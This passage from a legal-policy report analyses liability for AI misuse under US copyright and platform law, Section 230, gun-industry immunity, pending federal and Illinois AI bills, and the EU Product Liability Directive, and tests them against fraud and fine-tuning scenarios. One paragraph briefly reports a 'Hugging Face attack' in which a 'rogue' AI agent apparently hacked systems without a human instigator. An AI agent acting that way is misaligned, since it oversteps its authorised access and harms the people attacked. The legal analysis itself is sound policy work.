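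Under *Viacom*, a copyright owner needs more evidence of control to defeat the safe harbour than to prove an ordinary vicarious liability claim. A website that would be vicariously liable under *Napster* might therefore still escape damages.

API providers gain less, because the safe harbour probably covers uploads and galleries but not the generation of pictures. For generated pictures, a takedown process could even count against the provider, because its records would show that the provider can refuse requests and close accounts. *Viacom*'s rule that this is not control applies only to the safe harbour. On the other hand, Cox's warnings to subscribers helped it against the charge of inducement. A provider that also hosts user material should probably comply with the safe harbour's conditions, but without expecting much protection for its model. An open-weight developer that hosts nothing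 for other people does almost nothing that the safe harbour would cover.

### Section 230 and its exceptions

Section 230, passed in 1996, gives much broader protection with far fewer conditions. An online service may not "be treated as the publisher or speaker" of information that comes from "another information content provider". If somebody libels a neighbour on Facebook, the neighbour can sue the author but not Facebook's owner, Meta, even if Meta ignored a complaint. A separate clause protects services that remove objectionable material in good faith.

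The U.S. Code's *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material* lists the exceptions to Section 230. The immunity doesn't cover intellectual property claims, so it can't help the provider in the image case. It doesn't cover federal criminal law either. There is no general exception for state criminal law, which could matter in Florida's investigation of OpenAI. Since 2018, victims of sex trafficking have been able to sue under the federal trafficking statute despite Section 230. This exception doesn't extend to forced labour, so someone who sues over being forced to make scam calls could still face a Section 230 defence.

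### Whose content is a model's output?

The fraud case falls within none of these exceptions, so the model provider's protection depends on whether the scam script is somebody else's content. Section 230 defines a content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of information. More than one person can be responsible for the same script, so the model provider isn't protected just because the customer wrote the prompt.

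Defenders of AI companies can argue that Section 230's definition of a covered service includes software that analyses, reorganises or translates content, and that a model only rearranges what other people wrote. The law firm Crowell & Moring argues that Section 230 extends to generative AI, and cites the Supreme Court's description of Twitter's algorithms as "agnostic" about content. But those algorithms distributed posts that users had written. An article in the Daily Journal answers the rearrangement argument with the law professor Eugene Volokh's point that people also build sentences from words they have met before, and that doesn't excuse them from libel. Brown's *Does Section 230 Protect AI* reports that Chris Cox, the former congressman who co-wrote Section 230, also thinks it does not protect AI output.

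The closest ruling to the fraud case is *Bouck v. Meta*, from March 2026. Investors lost money on Chinese penny stocks after seeing fraudulent advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. They alleged that the scammers had used Advantage+ Creative, a Meta tool that generates new text and images from an advertiser's message. Judge Richard Seeborg accepted that the tool would not have produced the false promises without the scammers, but he ruled that Section 230 did not bar the claim because the language was "still the creation of Meta". On the same day he dismissed *Suddeth v. Meta*, another suit over stock scams, because the claimants complained only that Meta's algorithms had spread the advertisements.

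Goldman (2026), in *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, reads *Bouck* as suggesting that Section 230 may cover a model that repeats a user's words or an indexed page, but not one that writes something new. Meta also argued that no employee knew about the fraud because software had reviewed the advertisements. Seeborg replied that a company that chooses to let software do the checking can't then plead ignorance. Goldman thinks the question of when a machine "knows" something deserved more careful treatment. If other judges agreed with Seeborg, an automated flag that no employee had read would count for much more in aiding-and-abetting claims.

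In June Seeborg dismissed the investors' case anyway, because a federal statute bars certain state-law suits over false statements that lead people to buy securities. The investors' allegation that Meta had helped write the false statements got their claims past Section 230 but brought them under that statute. The statute would not bar a suit over a phone call that tricks somebody into revealing a password.

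The provider whose model wrote the scam script would be unprotected under Seeborg's reasoning. The case is closer for a voice model that reads out words the caller typed, because the caller wrote the lie. The victim would argue that a convincing fake voice is part of the deception.

Companies that only host other people's AI output keep their immunity. A federal judge held that Section 230 barred California from making platforms remove election deepfakes that users had posted (*Court sides with Musk, X on California law restricting election-related AI deepfakes*, Washington Examiner). Another judge dismissed claims that Google had falsely advertised its app store as safe despite scam apps, though the claimants may try again (*Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now*, Law360). The lawsuits over Grok could test liability for both hosting and generating content, since X hosts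 the posts and xAI's model makes the pictures. *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits* (Miller, 2026) describes one brought by three Tennessee teenagers.

Section 230 is also harder for open-weight developers to invoke. It protects services that give multiple users access to a computer server, but someone who runs a downloaded model at home doesn't use the developer's server. A site that hosts the weights has a much better claim to protection.

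### Why AI companies have rarely pleaded it

Tran (2026), in *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?*, wrote that nobody had materially raised Section 230 in a case about AI-generated text. That overlooks *Bouck*, decided three weeks earlier, but AI developers have largely avoided the defence. Tran argues that they hope to use both Section 230 and the First Amendment, and don't want to risk a ruling that output isn't speech, which could deprive them of both defences. OpenAI didn't need to take that risk when a radio host sued because ChatGPT had falsely linked him to embezzlement, and it won in 2025 under ordinary defamation law.

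The two defences also conflict, because a First Amendment defence is stronger if the output is the company's own speech, while Section 230 requires it to be somebody else's. An AI company that told one court its model merely rearranges other people's writing could expect copyright owners to quote that statement against it in another court.

Claimants have helped keep the question of whether Section 230 covers AI output out of court by suing over the design of chatbots. In the Character.AI case, the judge declined to decide at an early stage whether the company was being treated as a publisher, according to Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026). AI companies have not been publicly confident that Section 230 protects them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, appeared to distance the industry from the law at a Senate hearing in 2023, according to Boies Schiller Flexner's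 *What the Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow for AI Tort Litigation*. That same year, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested from the bench that Section 230 might not cover AI output.

The defence has also become less valuable. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 protects a company from liability but not from being sued, according to *section 230*, Masnick and Beadon's collection of posts on the blog Techdirt. Masnick objects that the law's main benefit was ending bad cases at the start.

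### The gun makers' shield

The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act (PLCAA) is the closest American law to a pure immunity for other people's misuse. Congress passed it in 2005, after several cities sued gun companies over the cost of violent crime. It bars most civil suits against gun makers and dealers over harm from someone's criminal or unlawful use of a gun. The immunity doesn't depend on responding to notices or on whose content is involved.

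The exceptions cover companies that did something wrong themselves. Victims can sue a dealer who supplied a gun to someone the dealer should have known was likely to hurt people with it. They can also sue a company that knowingly broke a law on selling or marketing guns, if the violation caused the harm. In 2019 Connecticut's highest court used this exception to let families of people murdered at Sandy Hook Elementary School sue Remington over its marketing of the rifle used in the shooting. The families settled for $73 million in 2022. Mexico's claim that gun makers had aided illegal sales relied on the same exception and failed.

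Victims can also sue over a defective gun, but if someone fired it in a deliberate crime, the Act treats the crime as the sole cause of the injury. This departs from ordinary negligence law, under which a foreseeable crime by someone else does not necessarily relieve a defendant of liability.

An equivalent law for AI would strongly protect the API provider in the fraud case. Even after the bank's warning, the victim could not use the exception for supplying a dangerous customer, because it requires a risk of physical injury. The victim would instead have to show that the provider had knowingly broken a statute on selling AI services.

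The comparison also omits the duties gun companies accept in return for protection. The PLCAA protects only gun makers and dealers that hold a federal licence, and licensed dealers must run background checks on buyers. An AI company needs no such licence to sell access to a model or publish its weights. Proposals to shield AI developers from liability for misuse would therefore need to specify what duties, if any, replace licensing and background checks.

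### Forty-eight hours to remove a picture

The Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025, makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate pictures of identifiable people without their consent, including realistic AI-generated ones. Since 19 May 2026, platforms that mainly host users' content must also remove such a picture within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces this duty, and the Act gives victims no right to sue a platform that ignores their requests.

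A platform that removes a picture in good faith is not liable for doing so, even if the picture turns out to be lawful. Unlike Section 512, the Act has no counter-notice procedure and no specific penalty for false requests. Critics fear that platforms will delete lawful pictures to be safe.

The removal duty clearly suits X, where people posted Grok's pictures, but not an API provider that returns pictures privately to its customers, because such a provider doesn't mainly host users' content. In the fine-tune case, a woman whose face appears in sexual pictures can have them removed from each forum that hosts them, but she can't use the Act to remove the altered model, because a file of weights is not a picture of her. The search for identical copies won't help much either, because the model can produce a slightly different picture every time.

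## Current bills and proposals on AI developers' liability

Some lawmakers want to protect AI developers from claims over their users' crimes, as Congress protected gun makers. Others want to treat AI as a product and hold developers liable when its design contributes to harm, even if a criminal was also involved. Only one of the American measures below, an Illinois safety statute, had become law by early December 2026, and it gives victims no right to sue. The bills in Congress will lapse unless both chambers pass them before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

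### The White House's proposed shield

On 20 March 2026 the White House published its National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence, four pages of recommendations to Congress. The administration wants federal law to override state laws that burden AI development. It also wants to stop states from penalizing AI developers "for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models" (Fox News, *White House unveils its first federal AI framework*). States would keep their generally applicable laws, including those on fraud, consumer protection and child safety, according to the law firm Steptoe (2026).

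Jenner & Block's *Takeaways from the White House's Framework for Artificial Intelligence* compares the White House's proposed shield to the gun makers' statutory defences. Proskauer's *White House AI Framework Stakes Out National Policy Position* distinguishes it from Section 230. The gun law is the closer match because, like the proposed shield, its protection doesn't depend on who wrote the content. But the gun law requires a licence and doesn't protect companies that supply dangerous customers, and the White House proposed no equivalent of either limit.

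The word "penalize" is also unclear. It certainly covers fines and prosecutions, but it may not cover damages that a state court awards to a victim. Florida's criminal investigation of OpenAI over the university shooting is hard to classify. The shield would forbid the state from punishing a developer for a gunman's crime, but the framework would preserve the accomplice rule that Florida relies on, because that rule applies to everybody. Federal claims, including all copyright claims, would continue either way because the proposal restricts only the states.

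The administration argues that a patchwork of state rules would hurt American competitiveness. Reason's *Trump just released a framework to govern AI* (2026) reports that Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, regards the framework as a "try-first" approach to AI policy. Tran also mentions the fairness argument that the law generally doesn't hold companies liable for what other people do with products they sell legally.

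Just Security's *Beware the AI Preemption Trap* replies that much of the harm begins with choices made during development, and that state law has long held manufacturers responsible for defects that make foreseeable misuse more likely. It also accuses AI companies of telling legislators that general laws on negligence and product liability are enough, then telling judges that those laws don't fit AI. It argues that preserving only general laws would reward this strategy. The charge is fair to the extent that AI companies have denied in court that chatbots are products, though a company can honestly think that a law is adequate and that a particular claim under it is weak.

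### Where a design duty ends

The harder dispute is over which state laws would count as penalising a developer for someone else's conduct. Tran gives California's SB 243 as an easy example of a law that would not. It requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for users in crisis, so an operator without one has broken the law whatever its users did. A duty to keep monitoring users and adapt safeguards as their behaviour changes is more vulnerable, because a developer could argue that the state is punishing it for what its users do. Tran expects states to respond by writing narrower mandates, which might be more precise or might do less.

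One way to distinguish liability for a company's own conduct from liability for its users' misuse is to ask whether the company could break the rule if nobody ever misused its model. A company that skips a required safety test breaks the rule even if it has no users. A fine for each fraud that a customer commits depends entirely on what customers do. Negligence falls in between, because the careless release comes first but the victim has no claim until a criminal acts. The company and the victim would therefore disagree about whether the lawsuit penalizes the company for the crime or compensates the victim for the release.

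Congress would have to settle the shield's scope in its wording. A clause like the gun law's, which makes a deliberate crime the sole cause of an injury, would end most state claims over misuse, including claims against a developer that had predicted the crime from its own tests. If Congress instead kept the ordinary rule that a foreseeable crime doesn't excuse a careless defendant, the shield would mainly block claims that are already difficult, such as a claim that a provider aided and abetted a customer it knew nothing about.

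### What Congress has drafted since

The main bipartisan proposal in the House, a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, does not include the liability shield. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released it in June 2026. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), the draft would for three years override state laws that specifically regulate model development, but it would preserve common-law remedies, including product liability claims. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

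In July the two representatives and four colleagues introduced a narrower bill, *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), in the U.S. Congress. It would require large developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks and to hire outside auditors, and developers of frontier models would have to report serious incidents. States could not add obligations on developers in those areas, but could still enforce general laws that don't target AI developers, so the bill would not block a fraud victim's negligence claim. The bill also lists publishing a model's weights as an example of a change that can require a new risk assessment and public report.

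The bill's one liability shield protects licensed inspectors. Someone injured in an AI disaster could sue an inspector only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious physical injury, and would need clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, few organisations would agree to assess a model that might cause billions of dollars of damage. But an inspector that can't be sued for carelessness has less reason to be strict, although it could still lose its licence.

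The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act argue that it gives the few largest developers a single national standard and spares smaller companies. One sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, conceded that the bill is "not perfect" and only a first step, according to the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The bill was pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

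Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reports that Senate negotiators were debating a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. According to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), the draft would also override state AI laws and let the federal government block unsafe models. A separate discussion draft by the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn would make developers and deployers responsible for preventing foreseeable harm, while letting states give people greater protection, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). Steptoe reports that Blackburn's draft would also curb Section 230 and create new rights to sue.

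In the autumn, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would make developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). This would fill the gap exposed by the Hugging Face attack, in which no human customer had committed a wrong for which OpenAI could be secondarily liable. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that senators from both parties thought liability would give companies more incentive to prevent such attacks. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) notes that Hawley's position conflicts with that of the White House and much of his own party.

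A week later, Trahan released a draft called the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers over harm their agents cause (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). It is still a draft. The same day, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a separate framework on catastrophic AI risks (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

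### Illinois and the hundredth victim

*SB3444* (2026), introduced in the Illinois General Assembly by Democratic state senator Bill Cunningham, would exempt AI developers from liability for "critical harms" unless they caused them intentionally or recklessly. A critical harm means at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of property damage. It must involve either a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it.

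In return, the developer would have to publish a safety and security protocol and a transparency report. It could instead qualify by agreeing to follow the European Union's safety requirements or by making a suitable agreement with a federal agency. The bill would cover only "frontier models," which the Illinois General Assembly defined as models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train or had a computing cost above $100 million.

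OpenAI supports Illinois SB 3444. PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026) describes this as a shift, because the company had mostly defended itself against restrictive bills. The best argument for the bill is that one catastrophe could ruin even a careful company, and the public would at least see the company's safety plans. Critics consider the liability shield unusually permissive.

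The threshold has the strange effect that one more victim can eliminate a developer's liability. Suppose a model helps somebody build a chemical weapon because its developer was careless but not reckless. If the weapon seriously injures 99 people, they can sue the developer for negligence, but if it seriously injures 100, none of them can.

The shield would also weaken the incentive to spend money on safety. In Ramakrishnan's example of the $5 billion company, if a jury would consider only the basic safety programme careless, expected damages under negligence law make it more expensive than the advanced one. If the basic programme was careless but not reckless, SB 3444 would remove those damages and make it $40 million cheaper than the advanced one.

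The Institute for Law & AI proposes the opposite rule for many of the same disasters. It would make AI developers and some deployers strictly liable for attacks on critical infrastructure and for harm from weapons of mass destruction, because the attackers usually can't afford to compensate their victims. This would shift the cost to a company that can pay at least part of it, but it could also bankrupt a careful developer, which SB 3444 tries to prevent.

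The rival bill, Illinois General Assembly's *SB3261* (2026), would require frontier developers and large chatbot providers to write, publish and follow a public safety and child protection plan. The state attorney general would set up a system for reporting safety incidents. Unlike SB 3444, the bill would make following the plan a duty in its own right, and would cover chatbot providers that had not trained a frontier model. Supporters can argue that it would apply to a company before anyone is hurt. Critics could object that reporting an incident does not compensate the people it injured.

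Both bills went to a panel on AI and social media in February 2026. On 22 May the Senate sent SB 3444 back to its Assignments Committee under a rule for bills that miss a deadline, which is the last action in the Illinois General Assembly's record of the bill. Governor JB Pritzker signed another safety bill, SB 315, in early July. It requires independent audits and takes effect in January 2027, but individuals can't sue under it, according to Legal Examiner's *Illinois's New AI Law Won't Let You Sue Over AI Harm*. People injured by AI in Illinois must still rely on general law.

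SB 3444 would also stop applying if the federal government adopted overlapping requirements, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026). The FRONTIER Act's rules on safety plans and audits seem to overlap with the bill's requirements. If Illinois revived and enacted SB 3444 and Congress then passed the FRONTIER Act, developers would probably lose the state protection and keep only the federal duties.

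### The AI LEAD Act

On 29 September 2025 Senator Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Hawley introduced the *AI LEAD Act* (2025) in the U.S. Congress, which referred it to the Senate Judiciary Committee. It had not become law by December 2026. The bill would settle by statute that an AI system is a product, and would let injured people sue its developer in federal court on four grounds:

1. The developer carelessly designed the system.
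2. The developer carelessly failed to provide adequate instructions or warnings.
3. The system did not match an express promise about it.
4. The system was unreasonably dangerous when somebody used it, or misused it in a reasonably foreseeable way.

The fourth ground imposes strict liability. Because it refers to misuse, a developer could not avoid liability merely by showing that a user broke its rules, if it should have expected people to break them. A claimant alleging a defective design would usually have to show that a reasonable alternative design could have reduced the risk.

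Claimants could recover for financial loss, damage to reputation and some emotional harm, which ordinary negligence law often excludes. Developers and deployers could not use their terms of service to waive people's rights or bar them from suing in a particular court. That would undermine arguments like the one xAI made when it sued Ashley St. Clair in Texas for suing in New York.

A deployer would be liable as a developer if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. It could also be liable in place of a developer that was insolvent or beyond the court's reach. In the hosted-app case, a court would normally dismiss a blameless deployer from the lawsuit if the model's developer was also a defendant and could pay. A deployer whose app used an anonymous or bankrupt developer's model would lack that protection. Businesses would therefore have a reason to choose suppliers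 that could pay damages, which would favour large API providers.

The AI LEAD Act's sponsors argue in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *One Pager* that liability would make companies prioritize safety without preventing innovation. The Center for Humane Technology's *New AI LEAD Act Sets Out to Hold Companies Liable* adds that people harmed by AI currently have no clear way to hold companies accountable.

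Drug and Device Law Blog (2025), which covers product cases, is sceptical of the bill, noting that its findings appear to rely on chatbot lawsuits in which no court had yet decided liability. The bill also covers software that makes predictions or recommendations by almost any computational method, so it would apply to a route planner as well as ChatGPT. It would override state law only where the two conflict, and states could still protect people more strongly, so developers would not get the single national rule they want. A similar state bill, SB3590 (2026), was introduced in Illinois in February.

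The bill has no exemption for small developers or free models. It would apply to any lawsuit filed after it became law, even if the harm happened before then.

### Product liability in the European Union

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive replaces a 1985 law and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to put it into national law. It counts software as a product, whether customers install it or use it over the internet, and treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. American courts still disagree about whether to treat AI providers this way.

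A claimant has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not carelessness. A court can order the company to disclose evidence and presume a defect if it refuses. The court can also presume a defect or causal link that the claimant shows is likely, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. A manufacturer owes the claimant full compensation even if another person's act contributed to the harm.

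These rules offer limited help to victims of misuse. The directive compensates for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost personal data. It does not cover purely financial loss or invasions of privacy on their own, so the victim in the fraud case would probably recover nothing. It also judges safety by reasonably foreseeable use, which includes misuse only if it is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as a child playing with a machine. Professional fraud hardly fits that description. The AI LEAD Act has no such limit on foreseeable misuse.

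A business that substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, then puts it on the market, becomes a manufacturer itself. The original manufacturer can defend itself by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when it released the product. But it can't use that defence for software or modifications that remain within its control. Under the directive, a manufacturer has control if it can still supply updates or if it authorises somebody else's modification.

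Under that definition, a claimant could argue that an open-weight provider "controls" every change to its model, because a permissive licence authorises everyone to modify it, even though the provider can't see any of the changes. The provider would not have control under American copyright law, which requires a practical ability to stop the infringer.

The directive excludes free and open-source software that a developer supplies outside a commercial activity. A university that publishes a model for other researchers should qualify. Charging for access makes the supply commercial, and accepting users' personal data can do so too. It is less clear whether the exclusion covers a company that gives its weights away to promote a paid service. The exclusion also assumes that people can freely use, modify and share the software, so a developer whose licence forbids harmful uses might lose it when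 a more permissive developer would keep it.

Supporters of the directive argue that people should be protected even when a product's defect is in its code. Technology companies have objected that strict liability for software will discourage innovation, while consumer groups wanted to shift more of the burden of proof to manufacturers.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law for fault-based claims, the AI Liability Directive. It would have helped claimants obtain evidence about high-risk systems and let courts presume, in some cases, that a company's fault had caused an AI system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Industry groups had called the proposal unnecessary alongside the AI Act and the new product rules. Axel Voss, the member of the European Parliament in charge of it, opposed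 its withdrawal. Fraud victims lose the most from the withdrawal, since they still have to bring fault-based claims under 27 different national laws.

### Control and profit in the old rules and the new

The table compares the platform rules with the proposals. "Profit" means that the defendant's income from the wrong, or from supplying the product, affects the result.

| Rule | Mental state | Control | Profit | Conditions for protection | Published weights |
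|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicarious copyright liability | None | Right and ability to supervise | Direct financial interest | None | Developer rarely has control |
| Contributory infringement after *Cox* | Intent | Not a test | Extra evidence only | None | Same test as for an API |
| Aiding and abetting | Awareness and knowing help | Not a test | Not a test | None | Developer usually knows too little |
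| Section 512 | Knowledge can end protection | "Something more" than power to remove | Ends protection if combined with control | Takedowns and a repeat infringer policy | Can protect a hosting site |
| Section 230 | Not a test | Not a test | Not a test | Somebody else's content | Harder for the developer to invoke |
| Gun makers' shield | Knowledge matters in some exceptions | Not a test | Not a test | Federal licence | No equivalent |
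| White House framework | Not a test | Not a test | Not a test | None | Same shield |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Shield ends at recklessness | Not a test | Not a test | Published safety documents, or an approved alternative | Same shield for frontier models |
| AI LEAD Act | Carelessness, or none under strict liability | Affects warnings and modifications | Not a test | None | No exemption |
| EU Product Liability Directive | None | Extends responsibility to updates and some modifications | Supply must be commercial | Specific defences | Exempts non-commercial open source |

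None of the proposals adopts the test for vicarious copyright liability. The EU directive comes closest to using that test's factors, control and profit, but it uses them for different purposes. A manufacturer's control over its product determines how long it is liable for changes to that product, and the directive applies only to products supplied commercially. A court would not consider whether the manufacturer earned more because of the victim's injury.

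Under the AI LEAD Act, the moment a product leaves its developer's control determines which risks the developer should have warned about and which later modifications it should have expected. The FRONTIER Act uses a company's income to decide how many duties it has. It defines a "large" developer as one that has had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years, so the thresholds measure size, not profit from misuse.

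Like the AI LEAD Act and the White House shield, SB 3261 doesn't use control or profit as a test of liability. Under these proposals, an image generator's liability would no longer depend on whether it charges $0.04 a picture or $20 a month. The AI LEAD Act would apply the same design standard to both services, and the White House shield would protect both.

### The fraud case under two opposed proposals

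The clearest contrast is between the AI LEAD Act and the White House's proposed shield. If Congress enacted the shield broadly, it would block state-law damages claims as well as fines.

If the provider in the fraud case ignores the bank's warning, the defrauded customer's best claim is aiding and abetting under California law. The broad shield would defeat that claim, even though one of the provider's employees knew about the fraud, because the claim depends on the caller's unlawful conduct. The bank, whose name the caller used, could still sue under federal trademark law.

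A narrower shield that preserved ordinary fraud law might let the customer keep the claim. A court would have to decide whether a general rule about helping fraudsters is a law "related to fraud" or a penalty for someone else's crime.

Under the AI LEAD Act, the customer could sue over the design of the voice model. The Act recognises financial loss as a harm, and scam calls are a foreseeable misuse. The customer would need to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk, such as a check that the user has permission to copy a voice. But if the scammer used a generic synthetic voice, that check would have made no difference. A filter for scripts in which a caller poses as a bank employee might have helped, but it would also have blocked the bank's own training material.

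It is unclear how this bill would treat the bank's warning. The design test applies as of the time of "sale or distribution", while the rule on warnings applies as of the time the product left the developer's control. But a hosted model never leaves the API provider's computers. If a court treated each new month of paid access as another distribution, it could consider what the provider learned from the bank. If it counted only the launch, the warning would come too late to affect the design claim. The customer could still bring a claim under state law, which the bill mostly preserves.

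The bank would have trouble suing under the AI LEAD Act. The bill's headings mention harm to businesses, but its section on who may sue lists only individuals, classes of individuals and government lawyers. The two proposals therefore help different kinds of victims. The bill would also make the caller liable for intentional misuse, but someone would have to find the caller before suing.

### The fine-tune case under the same proposals

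In the earlier example, either of two developers might have published the model that the stranger trained to make sexual pictures of real people. The first left pornography in its training data, while the second removed it and tested how well the model resisted fine-tuning.

Under the broad shield, a woman in the pictures could not recover from either developer under state law, because the stranger and the people who used the altered model committed the unlawful acts. The shield would probably block her even if she argued that she was suing over the choice of training data, which is a design decision, because she has no injury without the later conduct. The second developer's extra work would give it no legal advantage. If the pictures showed children, state child protection laws might apply, because the White House wants to preserve them.

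SB 3444 would not affect her claim, because her injury is not a critical harm and training an image model generally takes far less computing power than the bill's threshold.

The AI LEAD Act would treat the developers differently. Its definition of design includes selecting the training data, so the first developer's choice of data could itself be the defect. The second developer showed that removing the pornography was a feasible alternative. The woman could claim for reputational damage and severe emotional distress.

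The first developer would point to the bill's defence for harm caused solely by a "substantial modification". But that defence applies only to strict liability, so she could still sue for careless design. A substantial modification must also be one that the developer neither authorised nor could reasonably have anticipated. People have altered image models in this way for years, so a developer could hardly call the change unforeseeable. The second developer has a much better defence, because it tested for this alteration and the stranger had to overcome its precautions.

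This is better than the broad shield because it rewards developers that took care, but it could be harsh on small developers. Under the bill, a student who publishes a free model is a developer with the same duties as a company worth billions, and one successful claim could bankrupt the student. The rule on existing harm makes this worse for anyone who has already published a model, because they could face a claim under the new law over weights they released years earlier and cannot take back.
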